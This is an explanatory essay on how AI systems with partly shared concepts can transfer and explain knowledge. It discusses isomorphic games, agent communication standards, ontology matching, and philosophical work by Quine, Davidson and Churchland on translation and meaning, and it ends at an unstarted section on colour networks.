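# Knowledge transfer and explanation between AI systems that share only some of their concepts

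## Concepts, ontologies and explanation between machines

In knowledge transfer, one AI system passes something it has learned to another that has not learned it. This is easy when both systems sort the world into the same categories, because the message only has to pick out a category the receiving system already uses. It becomes hard when the two systems learned separately, from different data or for different tasks, and one relies on a category for which the other has no ready counterpart. Can the first system explain the category to the second, and how could an observer tell that the explanation had worked?

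Designers of software agents have often avoided the difficulty of partly shared concepts by agreeing on a formal language before the agents interacted. This is harder when companies connect agents that run on models from different makers, with no common training history. Researchers also use one language model to explain the internals of another, and the explaining model must describe its findings in categories that may not fit the model under study.

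An explanation has to suit its receiver. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), a paper about models that explain things to people, describes a model that has every incentive to explain but no information about what its user already knows. Such a model may manage to explain simple concepts by guessing, but it depends on luck or on giving very long explanations. A model explaining something to another model lacks the same information, but it may be able to get it in ways that no human teacher can, such as by passing internal states directly from one model to the other.

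Most current AI systems read and write English, but Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that a shared language does not guarantee shared concepts. One of their examples is an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. As long as every wolf pictured stood in snow, its answers would not have revealed this. The paper is about people and machines, but the same mismatch could go unnoticed between two classifiers.

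### Representations, concepts and ontologies

A neural network turns an input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. The values a layer computes for an input are called activations. A representation is a pattern of these values that stands for the input or part of it. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) describes image classifiers in a common way, as an encoder that maps each image to a point in a high-dimensional space and a head that predicts a class from that point. The paper adopts the linear representation hypothesis, that a meaningful property such as stripes corresponds to a direction in the space. Under this hypothesis, researchers can compute how strongly an image shows the property from the position of its point.

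Finding such a direction does not show that the network uses it. A concept is a category or variable that a system uses to sort cases, predict and act. Rane and colleagues similarly hold that measures of similarity between whole representations give clues about concepts but do not guarantee that a model uses them as a person would.

Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a stricter definition, which rests on Kolmogorov complexity. Write K(x | y) for the length of the shortest computer program that outputs x when given y. Hu treats an agent's experience as a string of bits, and its concepts as strings x₁, …, xₙ that have to fit together with that experience so that, for every i,

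K(xᵢ | all the other parts) ≈ 0,

up to a small logarithmic term. In words: take away any one part, and a very short program restores it from the rest. A parity bit is the simplest case. Of the bits 1, 0 and 1, where the last records whether the other two add up to an odd number, any two fix the one that is missing. The condition ties a concept to experience, since nothing could restore a long label that had no connection with the other parts.

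This approach is useful for studying explanation because it measures how long a message must be to convey a concept to a particular receiver. Conveying "horse" from English to Chinese takes one dictionary entry, while people who have never met a horse need an account of its anatomy and behaviour, and contrasts with other animals. The message shrinks as the receiver's own experience grows, and at its shortest it is only what Hu calls a seed, from which the receiver rebuilds the concept for itself. Nobody can compute the minimum length exactly, because no program computes K for arbitrary strings. A short message that works shows that the minimum is small, but it may also be small when many messages have failed.

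The word "ontology" comes from philosophy, where it means the study of what exists. In AI it has two senses. A formal ontology is a written, machine-readable list of categories and relations that several systems share, such as a catalogue of diagnoses for hospital software. An internal ontology is the set of categories a system uses to predict and act, whether or not anyone has written them down. Two systems can fully comply with the same formal ontology and still have different internal ontologies.

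The sender is the system that has a concept, and the receiver is the system that is to acquire it. Overlap is the extent to which two systems' representations or concepts correspond under a stated measure. A translation map is a function that turns one system's representations into the other's.

### Copying, informing and explaining

Engineers use the term "knowledge transfer" for many methods. *Transferable XAI* (2026) mentions, among others, transfer learning, which applies a model's knowledge to new data or tasks, and federated learning, which combines what several subsystems have learned. These methods aim to improve performance, and they can do so without any system explaining anything.

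Distillation, in which engineers train a student model on a teacher model's outputs, is the clearest case of copying a behaviour. The student may come to give the teacher's answers to almost every question without either model ever stating what the answers depend on. Informing means reporting something about one case, such as that the fruit in the basket is an avocado, and it is useful only if the receiver already distinguishes avocados from other fruit. Explaining a concept gives the receiver a category that it did not use before. In an example of Hu's, one agent tells another that avocados are edible. If the second agent has never seen an avocado, the statement is useless until it can recognise one. A few examples, some typical features or a short description will usually be enough for that, without a list of every avocado in the world.

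*Model-to-Model Knowledge Transmission (M2KT)* (2025) examines whether a teacher can pass on structured understanding without training examples or logits, the raw scores behind a model's output probabilities. The teacher exports packets of concept embeddings, attention patterns and reasoning traces, and an extra layer maps them into the student's representation space. The proposal is hard to classify because the student copies no outputs but might still copy internal patterns without understanding them. The experiments so far are preliminary and use symbolic reasoning tasks.

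A sender has explained a concept when the receiver can apply it to new cases and combine it with its existing knowledge. These abilities are a better guide to whether the explanation worked than the form of the message. Testing on new cases guards against memorised answers, and testing combination guards against a receiver that can label cases correctly but do nothing else with the concept.

Rane and colleagues give the example of a young child who believes that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. An adult can tell the child that these two glasses hold the same, and the child can repeat it. But the child has the concept of volume only when it can also judge correctly about a jug and a bowl that nobody has mentioned, and use that judgement to say whether two children got fair shares of juice. Learners can also generalise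 too far. *Transferable XAI* notes that when people transfer too little from an earlier explanation, it doesn't make learning easier, and when they transfer too much, they apply it to cases it does not fit.

### Two games with one structure

Suppose that agent A plays a game with numbers. Two players take turns to choose a number from 1 to 9, neither may choose a number that has already gone, and the first to hold three numbers that sum to 15 wins. Agent B plays noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), in which players take turns to mark the cells of a three-by-three board and the first to fill a line of three wins. A adds, while B looks for lines. The two games are nevertheless the same game, as one arrangement of the numbers makes plain:

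| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Middle | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Bottom | 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, every column and both diagonals sum to 15. Exactly eight sets of three different numbers from 1 to 9 have that sum, and the board has exactly eight lines, so each set matches one line. Mathematicians call such games isomorphic, and the square is a translation map between them. The agents could play each other with only nine agreed names for the moves, which would be a minimal formal ontology. A would take each name to stand for a number and B would take it to stand for a cell, and neither would need to know what it stood for to the other.

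The square translates categories as well as moves. B's "corner" becomes A's "even number", because 2, 4, 6 and 8 stand at the corners. The centre is 5, and the sides are the remaining odd numbers. Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1998), in *Isomorphic Representations Lead to the Discovery of Different Forms*, point out that these categories matter in play because the centre lies on four winning lines, each corner on three and each side on two. A can derive the same counts by arithmetic. Three numbers have an odd sum only if all three are odd or exactly one is. Two of the eight winning sums, 1 + 5 + 9 and 3 + 5 + 7, contain only odd numbers. Each of the other six contains two even numbers, so the four even numbers fill twelve places, three each.

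A short game, described in both vocabularies, runs as follows.

| Player | In A's terms | In B's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Opener | takes 2 | marks the top-left corner |
| Opponent | takes 5 | marks the centre |
| Opener | takes 8 | marks the bottom-right corner |
| Opponent | takes 6, and needs 4 for 6 + 5 + 4 | marks the top-right corner, and threatens a diagonal |
| Opener | takes 4, which blocks, and now needs 9 (2 + 4 + 9) or 3 (8 + 4 + 3) | marks the bottom-left corner, which blocks, and now threatens the left column and the bottom row |

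Players call a position a double threat when a player has two different moves, each of which would win at once, so the opponent can stop only one. The concept can be defined in terms of "move" and "win", without sums or lines. Since both agents have those two concepts, one can pass it to the other without loss.

The opponent's mistake was choosing 6. In *The Interaction between Perceptual and Cognitive Processes*, Zhang (1993) set students against a program that always opened with an even number, and reports that they could draw by taking 5, then any odd number, and then blocking. If the first three moves are 2, 5 and 8, for instance, replying with 7 forces the opener to take 3, which makes only one threat, whereas replying with 6 forces it to take 4, which makes two.

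People who play one version mostly do not find the categories of the other unaided. Zhang gave eighty students one of four versions of the game (the other two used shapes and colours) and up to fifty games in which to reach ten draws in a row. Far fewer succeeded with the numbers than with the lines. Zhang and colleagues later had ninety students play two versions in succession against a program, without telling them that the games were related. The students could force a draw by twice choosing any even number. In the number version, more students settled on one fixed sequence, such as 2 and then always 4, and wrote down nothing about the wider rule. The students' moves gave no sign that they had carried the structure of one version over to the next.

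Impatience may explain some of this, since the task ended at ten draws and a fixed sequence was a quick way to get there. Students are also only a rough guide to neural networks. But a perfect translation map existed throughout, and it helped the players little while nobody told them about it.

### Where the translation becomes awkward

A and B overlap completely on the rules, but only partially on any concepts the agents may use beyond them.

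B can rotate the board a quarter turn clockwise. Every line remains a line, so if B knows how to answer one corner opening, it can answer all four. In A's numbers, this turn sends 2 to 6, 6 to 8, 8 to 4 and 4 to 2, sends 7 to 1, 1 to 3, 3 to 9 and 9 to 7, and leaves 5 alone. This mapping looks arbitrary to an agent that only adds. Multiplying each number by three and keeping the last digit produces the same mapping (6 gives 18, hence 8), but A never multiplies in its game and would have to acquire a new operation to use this rule. A half turn is much easier for A because it only replaces each number with its difference from ten.

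The distance between B's concept and A's vocabulary thus depends on which operations A already has. This dependence also limits what we can conclude from Hu's measure in so small a case. Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but with only nine numbers, that constant can outweigh everything else.

With "larger than", B is the one that has trouble. A can tell at once that 9 is larger than 8 and 8 larger than 7. For B this would be an order of the nine cells with no spatial pattern, in which the left side comes before the bottom-right corner, which comes before the top side, and so on. B couldn't work the order out from the winning lines either, because a quarter turn of the board leaves every line intact but moves 6 to the position of 8 and 8 to the position of 4, so the smaller number of the pair becomes the larger. B could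 memorise the list and then answer correctly about any two cells, but it would have no way to work out where 10 belongs.

Changes to the rules show the same differences. If the target became 16, A would just use the new total, while B would face eight winning sets of cells, none of which is a line. If diagonals stopped counting, B would adapt at once, but A would have to drop two of its sums. If A had only copied B's moves, it would not know which two. But if B had explained "corner" as "even number" and "centre" as "five", A could work out the answer after being told that a line from corner to corner through the centre no longer wins. It would drop the sums in which five joins two even numbers, 2 + 5 + 8 and 4 + 5 + 6. A could handle this new case by combining the borrowed concept with its own arithmetic.

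The explanation holds only for this board. The four-by-four magic square in Dürer's engraving *Melencolia I* has 16, 13, 4 and 1 at its corners. If A had concluded that "corner" means "even number", it would be right in every position of the small game but wrong about the 13 and the 1 in Dürer's square.

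## Vocabularies agreed in advance and their limits

The players of the number game and the board game could play each other once they had agreed on nine names for the moves. In the early 1990s, researchers tried the same approach for whole fields, such as planning and scheduling, by writing down a field's categories so that every program working in it could use them.

Gruber (1993), in *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications*, gave a definition that researchers still cite. An ontology is "an explicit specification of a conceptualization", and a conceptualization consists of the objects, concepts and relations that someone presumes to exist in an area of interest. Each entry has a name, a text for human readers, and axioms, which are logical statements that restrict how a program may use the name. Gruber's system Ontolingua translated such entries into the languages of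 several existing AI systems. One of his examples, the relation "connects", has this axiom:

connects(x, y) ⇒ component(x) ∧ component(y) ∧ ¬subpart-of(x, y) ∧ ¬subpart-of(y, x)

Under this axiom, if x connects to y, then both are components and neither is part of the other. The converse doesn't follow, so the axiom doesn't settle when two components are connected. A program could use "connects" to mean "comes from the same factory as" without breaking any rule, as long as it never paired a component with one of its own parts. A programmer who read the English text would see the mistake, but Ontolingua passed that text along without parsing it.

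For Gruber, an agent commits to an ontology if its observable actions are logically consistent with the definitions, however it stores its knowledge internally. Very different programs can therefore work together, but the commitment guarantees "consistency, but not completeness", because the ontology does not specify which questions an agent will be able to answer. Gruber adds in a footnote that the programmers are really the ones who commit to using the terms consistently. This matters for systems whose categories come from training, because nobody chose those categories or can promise that they match the definitions.

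### What a message contains

Agents that share a vocabulary also need a format for messages. An early survey by Labrou, Finin and Peng describes the two agent languages that had full specifications at the time, KQML and FIPA-ACL. Both separate the content of a message from its speech act, which is what the sender is doing with that content, such as asking or asserting. KQML expresses the act with a verb called a performative, such as "ask-if", "tell", "reply" or "perform" (Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne, 2013, lecture slides). Agents could write the content in KIF, the logical notation that Gruber used for his axioms.

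FIPA, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, was an association of companies and universities. Its *ACL Message Structure Specification* (FIPA, 2002) defines thirteen message fields. If a greengrocer's stock agent told a botanical garden's agent that plums were in stock, the main fields would look like this.

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Performative | inform | The sender intends the receiver to believe the content |
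| Sender and receiver | the shop's agent, the garden's agent | Identify the two parties |
| Content | (in-stock plum) | Carries the statement |
| Language | KIF | Names the notation of the content |
| Ontology | shop-produce | Names the vocabulary that gives the symbols their meaning |

Most of the remaining fields are for managing the conversation, for instance by setting a deadline for the reply. Only the performative is mandatory. Agents may leave out the ontology field when their community already knows which vocabulary applies.

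An agent that does not recognise a value can reply "not-understood". This reply flags unknown words, but not cases where both agents know the word "fruit" and apply it to different things. FIPA's standard leaves the receiver to interpret the content and allows the two agents to interpret the same referring expression differently.

Newer protocols for agents built on language models mostly standardise how messages are formatted and exchanged. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google released in 2025, an agent publishes a machine-readable card that lists its skills, and other agents send it tasks and follow their progress. The card describes the skills in ordinary language, which the model reading it has to interpret. The Natural Language Interaction Protocol, from the standards body Ecma International, likewise sets a common format for messages whose content can be plain prose, and neither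 protocol defines the words that agents use.

*Toward Agentic AI-Ready Workflows in Built Environment Organizations* (2026), a review of research on the building industry, also finds that systems can mostly parse one another's files but share an interpretation of the data only within isolated applications. According to the review, the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools and data, handles the format of such exchanges and part of their meaning.

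### Matching two ontologies

When two organisations have each written their own ontology, someone has to work out which categories correspond, a task called ontology matching. Suppose a shop divides produce into Fruit and Vegetable, a garden divides plant parts into Fruit, Leaf and Root, and both list the same ten items.

| | Garden: Fruit | Garden: Leaf | Garden: Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop: Fruit | plum, cherry, grape, orange | rhubarb | none |
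| Shop: Vegetable | tomato, cucumber, pumpkin | spinach | carrot |

The shop sorts plants by how people eat them, and the garden sorts them by which part people eat. Rhubarb is under Leaf because the part people eat is the leaf stalk. The two Fruit categories share four items, but neither contains the other.

A matching program first lists candidate correspondences. Here there are six possible pairs of categories, and the program can compare categories by name, by position in the two trees and by the items filed under them. Comparing names suggests matching Fruit in one tree with Fruit in the other.

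For each candidate, the program then classifies the two categories as equal, one narrower than the other, overlapping, or having nothing in common. It attaches a confidence, usually between 0 and 1. The two Fruits would get 1 if the program judged equality by names alone, or 4/8 (0.5) if it divided the number of shared items by the number of items in either category.

The last step is a check for contradictions. Suppose the program has asserted that the two Fruit categories are equal and that "tomato" means the same in both lists. Tomatoes are under Fruit in the garden's list, so they must also be Fruit in the shop's. But the shop's list has them under Vegetable, and nothing in it can be both. One of these statements must be dropped, and the best choice is the equality of the two Fruit categories. The check finds the error only because the lists include an item they classify differently.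 It would find nothing wrong if the only items were plums, cherries, grapes and oranges.

Suppose the shop's agent asks the garden's agent for everything that counts as Fruit in the shop. The right answer is the four shared items and rhubarb. The relation asserted by the matching program determines what the garden's agent can send.

| Relation of the garden's Fruit to the shop's | What the garden's agent can send | What goes wrong |
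|---|---|---|
| Equal | Its seven fruits, as the full answer | Three items are wrong and rhubarb is missing |
| Narrower | Its seven fruits, as part of the answer | Three items are wrong, though the shop at least knows that others may be missing |
| Broader | Its seven fruits, as possible cases | It cannot pick out the right four, and it wrongly rules out rhubarb |
| Overlapping | Nothing definite | It makes no false statement but cannot decide any case |
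| Both belong to produce | All ten items | Five items are wrong because the distinction is gone |

Combining the garden's categories does not help, because any combination that includes plums also includes tomatoes, and any that includes rhubarb also includes spinach. The garden's agent would need another distinction, roughly whether people eat the item as a dessert. Matching can show that this distinction is missing but cannot supply it.

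*Automated Agent-to-Agent Ontology Reconciliation for Cognitive Network Management Systems* (Janz, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that established matching tools mostly target large published ontologies, especially in biomedicine, and pass the harder decisions to a human reviewer. Since 2023, researchers have added language models to these tools. Some ask a model whether two terms correspond, and others have it define each term and then compare the definitions. Language models should help with the two meanings of "fruit", because people have often written about them. For a category that only one firm uses, a model has little information beyond the labels, definitions and examples that the firm supplies.

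### Where a fixed vocabulary falls short

An agent can state only what the agreed vocabulary covers. Janz and colleagues describe two systems that exchange requests for network services without revealing which equipment carries them. An auditor then asks whether that equipment lies inside a certain region, and the systems cannot answer in the agreed vocabulary. Janz and colleagues propose extending the vocabulary just enough to answer this question, then either keeping or dropping the extension. This works well when both sides could easily describe what is missing but had never needed to.

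A mismatch is harder to notice when two parties use the same term for different cases. Zaccarini and Masolo (2025), in *Coordination, Semantics and Ontologies*, point out that two parties can agree on which sentences of a formal theory are true while taking them to describe different states of the world. They warn that people who assume they agree because they share an ontology risk serious mistakes that are hard to detect.

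They also doubt that agents need a shared ontology to exchange information. In their example, whenever it is about to rain, one person says that Zeus is in a bad mood. A listener who believes in no gods, and suspects that the world is a simulation, can still learn to expect rain from this remark. The listener gains a useful signal for rain but does not learn the concept of Zeus, so could not predict what else the speaker would blame on him.

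One reply is to compare cases as well as terms. Williams (2004), in *Learning to Share Meaning in a Multi-Agent System*, built agents that do this with web pages. Each agent had a set of bookmark folders, and each folder counted as a concept. A learning algorithm produced rules for assigning pages to folders based on the words they contained. Some rules were odd, such as one that assigned pages containing "because" but not "danny" to the folder on pet dogs.

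To ask about a concept, an agent sends its name and pointers to some example pages. The receiver applies its own rules to these pages and works out

v = f / k,

where k is the number of examples and f is the number that its rules place in one of its own folders. It compares v with two thresholds, which depend on how reliable its rules for that folder were in training. Above the upper threshold it reports that it knows the concept, below the lower one that it does not, and in between that it may. With thresholds of 0.7 and 0.2, for example, a score of 0.6 means "may know". If the receiver knows or may know the concept, it returns examples of its own. The first agent then tests the ones returned as known against its own rules before it records a match.

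Checking the match in both directions matters when categories only partly overlap. If the shop's agent sent its five fruits, the garden's agent would place four of them in its own Fruit category. With the same thresholds, that score of 0.8 would count as knowing the concept. If the garden's agent sent back all seven of its fruits, the shop's agent would accept only four, and the score of about 0.57 would leave the match unconfirmed. A small sample could still be misleading. If the garden's agent sent just two of its fruits at random, there is a 2 in 7 chance that the shop's agent would accept both.

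Williams's results were weak. He gave groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents folders from a web directory, with ten training pages per concept, and tested them on different pages. When agents searched for concepts like their own, precision (the share of retrieved concepts that were relevant) was between 0.02 and 0.035, and recall (the share of relevant concepts that the agents retrieved) was between 0.09 and 0.166. Williams attributes the low scores partly to the small samples and partly to agents querying others that did not have the concept.

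Williams then let agents learn which other words could stand in for a missing one. An agent might treat a page as if it contained "methods" when it contained "this" and "management". With eight agents, precision rose from 0.034 to 0.085 and recall from 0.126 to 0.336. These scores do not measure how often the matches were correct, because he counts a concept as relevant when the agents themselves report that they know it.

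The method also assumes that all agents can look up the same pages and perceive them without error. Programs that sort web pages can meet this condition, but it would be much harder for two robots with different sensors, because their examples of the same thing might not look alike.

Shared standards are also hard to maintain because the people who pay for them are often not those who benefit. The building industry's shared standard, IFC, was meant to let programs exchange the meaning of building data. According to the same review of that industry, it fell short for decades, largely for economic reasons. Everyone gains from shared definitions, but each firm bears its own costs, and firms that work together for a single project have little reason to invest in a common system.

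Automation could lower those costs. In *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) note that the hand-built knowledge base Cyc required large investments and remained incomplete. They contrast it with AutoSchemaKG, which derives categories from text and reached 92% semantic alignment with human-made ones without manual work. Automation addresses the cost of writing an ontology better than the difficulty of agreeing on one, because if every firm can generate its own at low cost, there may be more ontologies to match.

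### Adding concepts after the standard is fixed

Standards also become outdated, because people and machines keep forming new concepts. Janz and colleagues, of Huawei, Ciena and Telefónica, propose that agents repair their shared vocabulary themselves. Their July 2026 Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the body that develops internet standards, outlines a procedure but does not test it.

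Each agent starts from a data model, the fixed structure in which its system stores information, and states the categories this structure implies. The two agents then discuss their differences in natural language, using descriptions, examples, counter-examples and reference works, and asking a human expert if necessary. They use the correspondences they agree on to generate a translator, ordinary code that converts one system's records into the other's. After testing the translator, they use it for everyday messages. The costly language models run only during the discussion, which the agents resume when a data model changes or the translator cannot handle a case.

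The draft classifies differences between systems by what is needed to resolve them. Two names for the same thing need only a dictionary entry, and two structures for the same content need a structural mapping. When one system draws finer distinctions than the other, it should convey only those the exchange requires. A concept with no counterpart in the receiver is harder to handle. The receiver must first work out whether it lacks the concept or only the word. If it lacks the concept, it can refuse the concept, apply a fixed policy, ask a human, or add the concept to its own ontology. The draft prefers the last option, which it calls self-extension, wherever the available descriptions support it.

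In the fruit example, the garden's agent could add a category "eaten as dessert" and store the shop's label for each of the ten items, which would let it answer the shop's request correctly. But if the garden acquired a fig tree, the agent could not tell from the stored labels whether figs belonged in the new category. An agent built on a language model might get this right because it already knows how people eat figs. In that case, it has used the description to build a new category from knowledge it already had. According to the draft, however, explanation cannot teach a concept to a party that has no basis for it, and the agents must report such a case rather than invent a correspondence.

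A false mapping can pass every test of the proposed kind as long as it can be reversed. By default, agents send records through the translator and back, and the translator passes if every record returns unchanged. Suppose the translator wrongly treats the two Fruits as equal. A record that lists rhubarb as Fruit in the shop's system becomes a record that lists it as Fruit in the garden's, and then returns unchanged. The draft warns that a correspondence can be faithful in form and still wrong in use. To detect that, the agents would have to compare how each side independently classifies the same cases, as Williams's agents did.

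Janz and colleagues suggest that standardising reference word lists may be more useful than standardising complete data models. Agents could relate their own categories to the words on such a list without all having to organise their data in the same way.

### Vocabularies for explanations and shared records

The ontologies above describe plants, buildings or networks. Beaumont, Yan and Collier (2025), in *Towards an Ontology for Uniform Representations of Agent State*, propose one that describes the agents themselves, so that an agent can explain its reasoning to another of a different design. In their example, a self-driving car brakes for a pedestrian, and the car behind, which has not detected the pedestrian, asks why. The two cars are programmed in different languages, Jason and ASTRA, but both designs represent beliefs, goals and plans.

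The proposal arranges such concepts on three levels. The lowest is specific to one programming language. The middle level contains the concepts of a general type of design, such as "belief" and "plan", and the two cars can communicate using these. An agent of this type and one built on a language model may have to use the top level, which has only four categories: constraints, whats, hows and wishes. At that level, a plan is classed as a "how" and a goal as a "wish".

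Moving up the ontology's levels makes agreement easier but loses detail. Beliefs, events, actions and intentions all count as "whats", so a car using only the top level could not tell another whether it believed a pedestrian was there or intended to brake. Beaumont and colleagues acknowledge that information may be lost or distorted between levels, and leave open how to evaluate the ontology. The cars would still need a separate vocabulary for pedestrians and roads.

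Gao and colleagues are concerned with what agents leave for others to use later. They propose that agents store each piece of knowledge as a record

κ = (c, f, C, π, ρ),

where c is the content, f the form in which it is stored, C the conditions under which it holds, π where it came from, and ρ its status, including how well tested it is. One of their examples concerns an online shop: when a request times out after the customer has submitted payment, check the order history before trying again. The conditions would state where this advice applies, and π would link to the attempts that support it. The paper asks that models other than the one that wrote a record be able to interpret it, and that records separate facts about the environment from advice that suited only an older model.

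The conditions give a reader more information than a term alone. If the garden's record on "fruit" included the condition "classified by plant part", the shop's agent would have a warning that the word might not mean what the agent expected. But agents have to write conditions in some vocabulary too, and the reader may misunderstand "plant part" just as it might have misunderstood "fruit".

Gao and colleagues report no experiments, but they propose comparing agents that use such records with agents that run on the same model and search the raw logs within the same budget. They expect the records to help most with reuse, with carrying corrections through to later conclusions, and with transfer to agents built on another family of models. They do not necessarily expect the records to improve accuracy on a single question.

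## Whether two systems can be said to share a concept

In the fruit example, a single tomato showed that the shop and the garden meant different things by "fruit". The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that some differences in meaning would never show up, however many cases we checked, because two translations of a word can both fit everything its speakers would ever say.

### Quine's rabbit

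In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, someone says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit" as a first guess. To test it, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in various situations and notes whether the speakers assent. If they dissent when a goat walks by, the word does not mean "animal".

Other candidate meanings pass every test of this kind. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached rabbit part, such as an ear still on its rabbit, and a rabbit stage, which is a short stretch of a rabbit's life. A speaker who meant either of these would assent in exactly the same situations as one who meant a rabbit.

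The linguist might point to the ear and then the foot of one rabbit and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" seems to favour "rabbit" as the translation, since an ear and a foot are different parts. But the linguist must first work out which of the speakers' phrases means "is the same as", and has only the same kind of evidence for that as for "gavagai". The speakers' "yes" is true under the interpretation in each row of this table.

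| Translation of "gavagai" | Translation of the sameness phrase |
|---|---|
| Rabbit | is identical to |
| Undetached rabbit part | is part of the same animal as |
| Rabbit stage | belongs to the same animal's life as |

Quine thinks incompatible translations of an entire language can fit all the evidence about what its speakers mean. He assumes that the only such evidence is what speakers would say in observable circumstances, and that a translator who changes the translation of one word can always compensate by changing others. He also concludes that no fact makes any one of these translations right. This stronger conclusion requires a further premise, that there is nothing more to meaning than this evidence could reveal, and many philosophers who accept the weaker conclusion reject the stronger one.

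A complete record of A's moves fits "5" in the number game and "centre" in the board game equally well. But Quine counts what speakers would do as well as what they have done, so if A adjusted easily to a target of 16, that would be evidence that it adds. The two games therefore differ from Quine's example of rabbits and undetached rabbit parts, which no change of circumstances would separate.

Gareth Evans (1975), in *Identity and Predication*, doubts that a translator can always compensate with reasonable adjustments to other words. Suppose the speakers say "blap gavagai" of white rabbits but not of a brown rabbit with one white foot. If "blap" meant "white" and "gavagai" meant "undetached rabbit part", they should say it of the brown rabbit too, because its foot is a white rabbit part. To keep "undetached rabbit part", the translator has to make "blap" mean something like "part of a white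 animal", and then adjust it again when the speakers use "blap" of snow. Evans thinks a theory of meaning should explain how people understand new combinations of words, and that translating "gavagai" as "rabbit" explains this far better. Quine's defenders can answer that this makes the translation more convenient without making it the only correct one.

David Lewis (1983) proposed in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* that some categories are more natural than others, and that a word means the most natural category that fits its use. "Rabbit" would then mean rabbits rather than rabbit stages. But it is difficult to say what makes a category natural without relying on our own habits of sorting. A commenter in the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* thinks Quine was right and knows of no way forward without strong assumptions about which properties can enter into meaning.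 The commenter suspects that a scientific account isn't entitled to such assumptions.

### Davidson on untranslatable schemes

Quine's linguist finds too many translations that work. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) argued that it makes no sense to suppose the opposite case, a language that can't be translated at all because its speakers divide up the world in a wholly different way. A conceptual scheme is supposed to be a system of categories that gives order to experience. Davidson assumes that speakers of different languages share a scheme if their languages can be translated into each other, so a wholly alien scheme would require a language with no significant range of translatable sentences.

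People who believe in conceptual schemes that can't be translated into ours usually say that such a scheme still counts as a language because it organises the world or experience, or because it fits them. Davidson replies that we can only organise something that has parts. Tidying a closet means arranging the shoes and shirts in it, and an instruction to arrange the closet but leave its contents alone would be baffling. A language that organises the world must therefore pick out separate things in it. To recognise that it does so, we have to pick out those things ourselves by familiar principles, so the language would be much like ours.

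Davidson also rejects the idea that a conceptual scheme is something that fits the evidence. A theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so an alien scheme would be one that is largely true but untranslatable. Davidson denies that we understand truth independently of translation. He relies on a test by the logician Alfred Tarski, which requires a theory of truth for a language such as German to yield statements like "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half of that statement translates the sentence quoted in the first. We could not write any such statement for a language we cannot translate at all.

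Davidson also considers a case where we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. Our only evidence would be our own translation of what they told us, and we might well start to doubt that translation.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that Davidson's argument confuses what we can understand with what there is. He imagines people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. If one of them followed Davidson's reasoning, he would wrongly conclude that adult talk about advanced physics expressed nothing beyond his own concepts. This seems a serious objection to any claim about what concepts are possible, though it is weaker against Davidson's claim about what an interpreter could have grounds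 to say.

Davidson accepts that translation can partly fail, as when one language has a word for a set of things that no word in another language picks out. We can identify such a gap because both languages deal with the same objects and most of the translation succeeds. For example, the shop's category "Fruit" has no counterpart in the garden's list, but anyone can state exactly where the two differ because both lists contain the same ten items. Davidson's argument depends on this shared background and is compatible with any number of local gaps.

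Davidson denies that such gaps reveal different conceptual schemes. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend calls it a "yawl". The two kinds of sailing boat differ in where the smaller mast stands, so your friend may have misjudged its position or may use the word "yawl" differently from you. If the view was clear, the second explanation is more likely. But you can only reach it by assuming that your friend is right about most other things, an assumption Davidson calls charity. In harder cases, nothing forces an interpreter to decide whether the difference is one of belief or of concept.

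We could say that the classifier that labelled snowy backgrounds "wolf" has a concept of wolves and wrongly takes snow as a sign of them, or that it has a concept of snow with the wrong name attached. Davidson's argument is little help in choosing between these descriptions, because he interprets speakers by asking which sentences they hold true, and an image classifier holds no sentences true. We can, however, inspect its internal states.

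### Positions in a network's space

From the late 1980s, Paul Churchland, a philosopher who drew on neural networks, defended a view that its critics called state-space semantics. The activations of a layer with three units can be plotted as a point in three-dimensional space. Churchland held that the meaning of a representation depends on where its point lies, so points close together have similar meanings. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) discusses one of his illustrations, in which each face occupies a region of a space whose dimensions are properties such as nose width. Churchland thought the real space for faces probably had at least twenty dimensions.

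Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore raised their main objection to Churchland's account in a 1992 book. On that account, two concepts are similar when they lie at similar positions in the same space. Two spaces are the same only if they have the same number of dimensions and those dimensions have the same meanings. Checking this requires knowing when two things have the same meaning, which is the question the account was supposed to answer. The problem is clearest when one network has three units and another has ten, because three numbers do not specify a position in a ten-dimensional space.

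Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that comparing two networks doesn't require matching their dimensions. If closeness captures meaning, as Churchland claimed, it is enough to compare the distances between points in one network with those in the other. Here are two invented networks with three items each.

| | Network X, two units | Network Y, three units |
|---|---|---|
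| Plum | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Cherry | (3, 0) | (1, 7, 1) |
| Carrot | (3, 4) | (1, 7, 9) |
| Distance from plum to cherry | 3 | 6 |
| Distance from cherry to carrot | 4 | 8 |
| Distance from plum to carrot | 5 | 10 |

The positions in X and Y have nothing in common, but every distance in Y is twice the corresponding distance in X. Laakso and Cottrell's measure is the correlation between the two lists of distances, each with m(m − 1)/2 entries for m items. Here the correlation is exactly 1, the highest possible value. Shifting, rotating, mirroring or uniformly enlarging either space would not change it.

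### The colour networks

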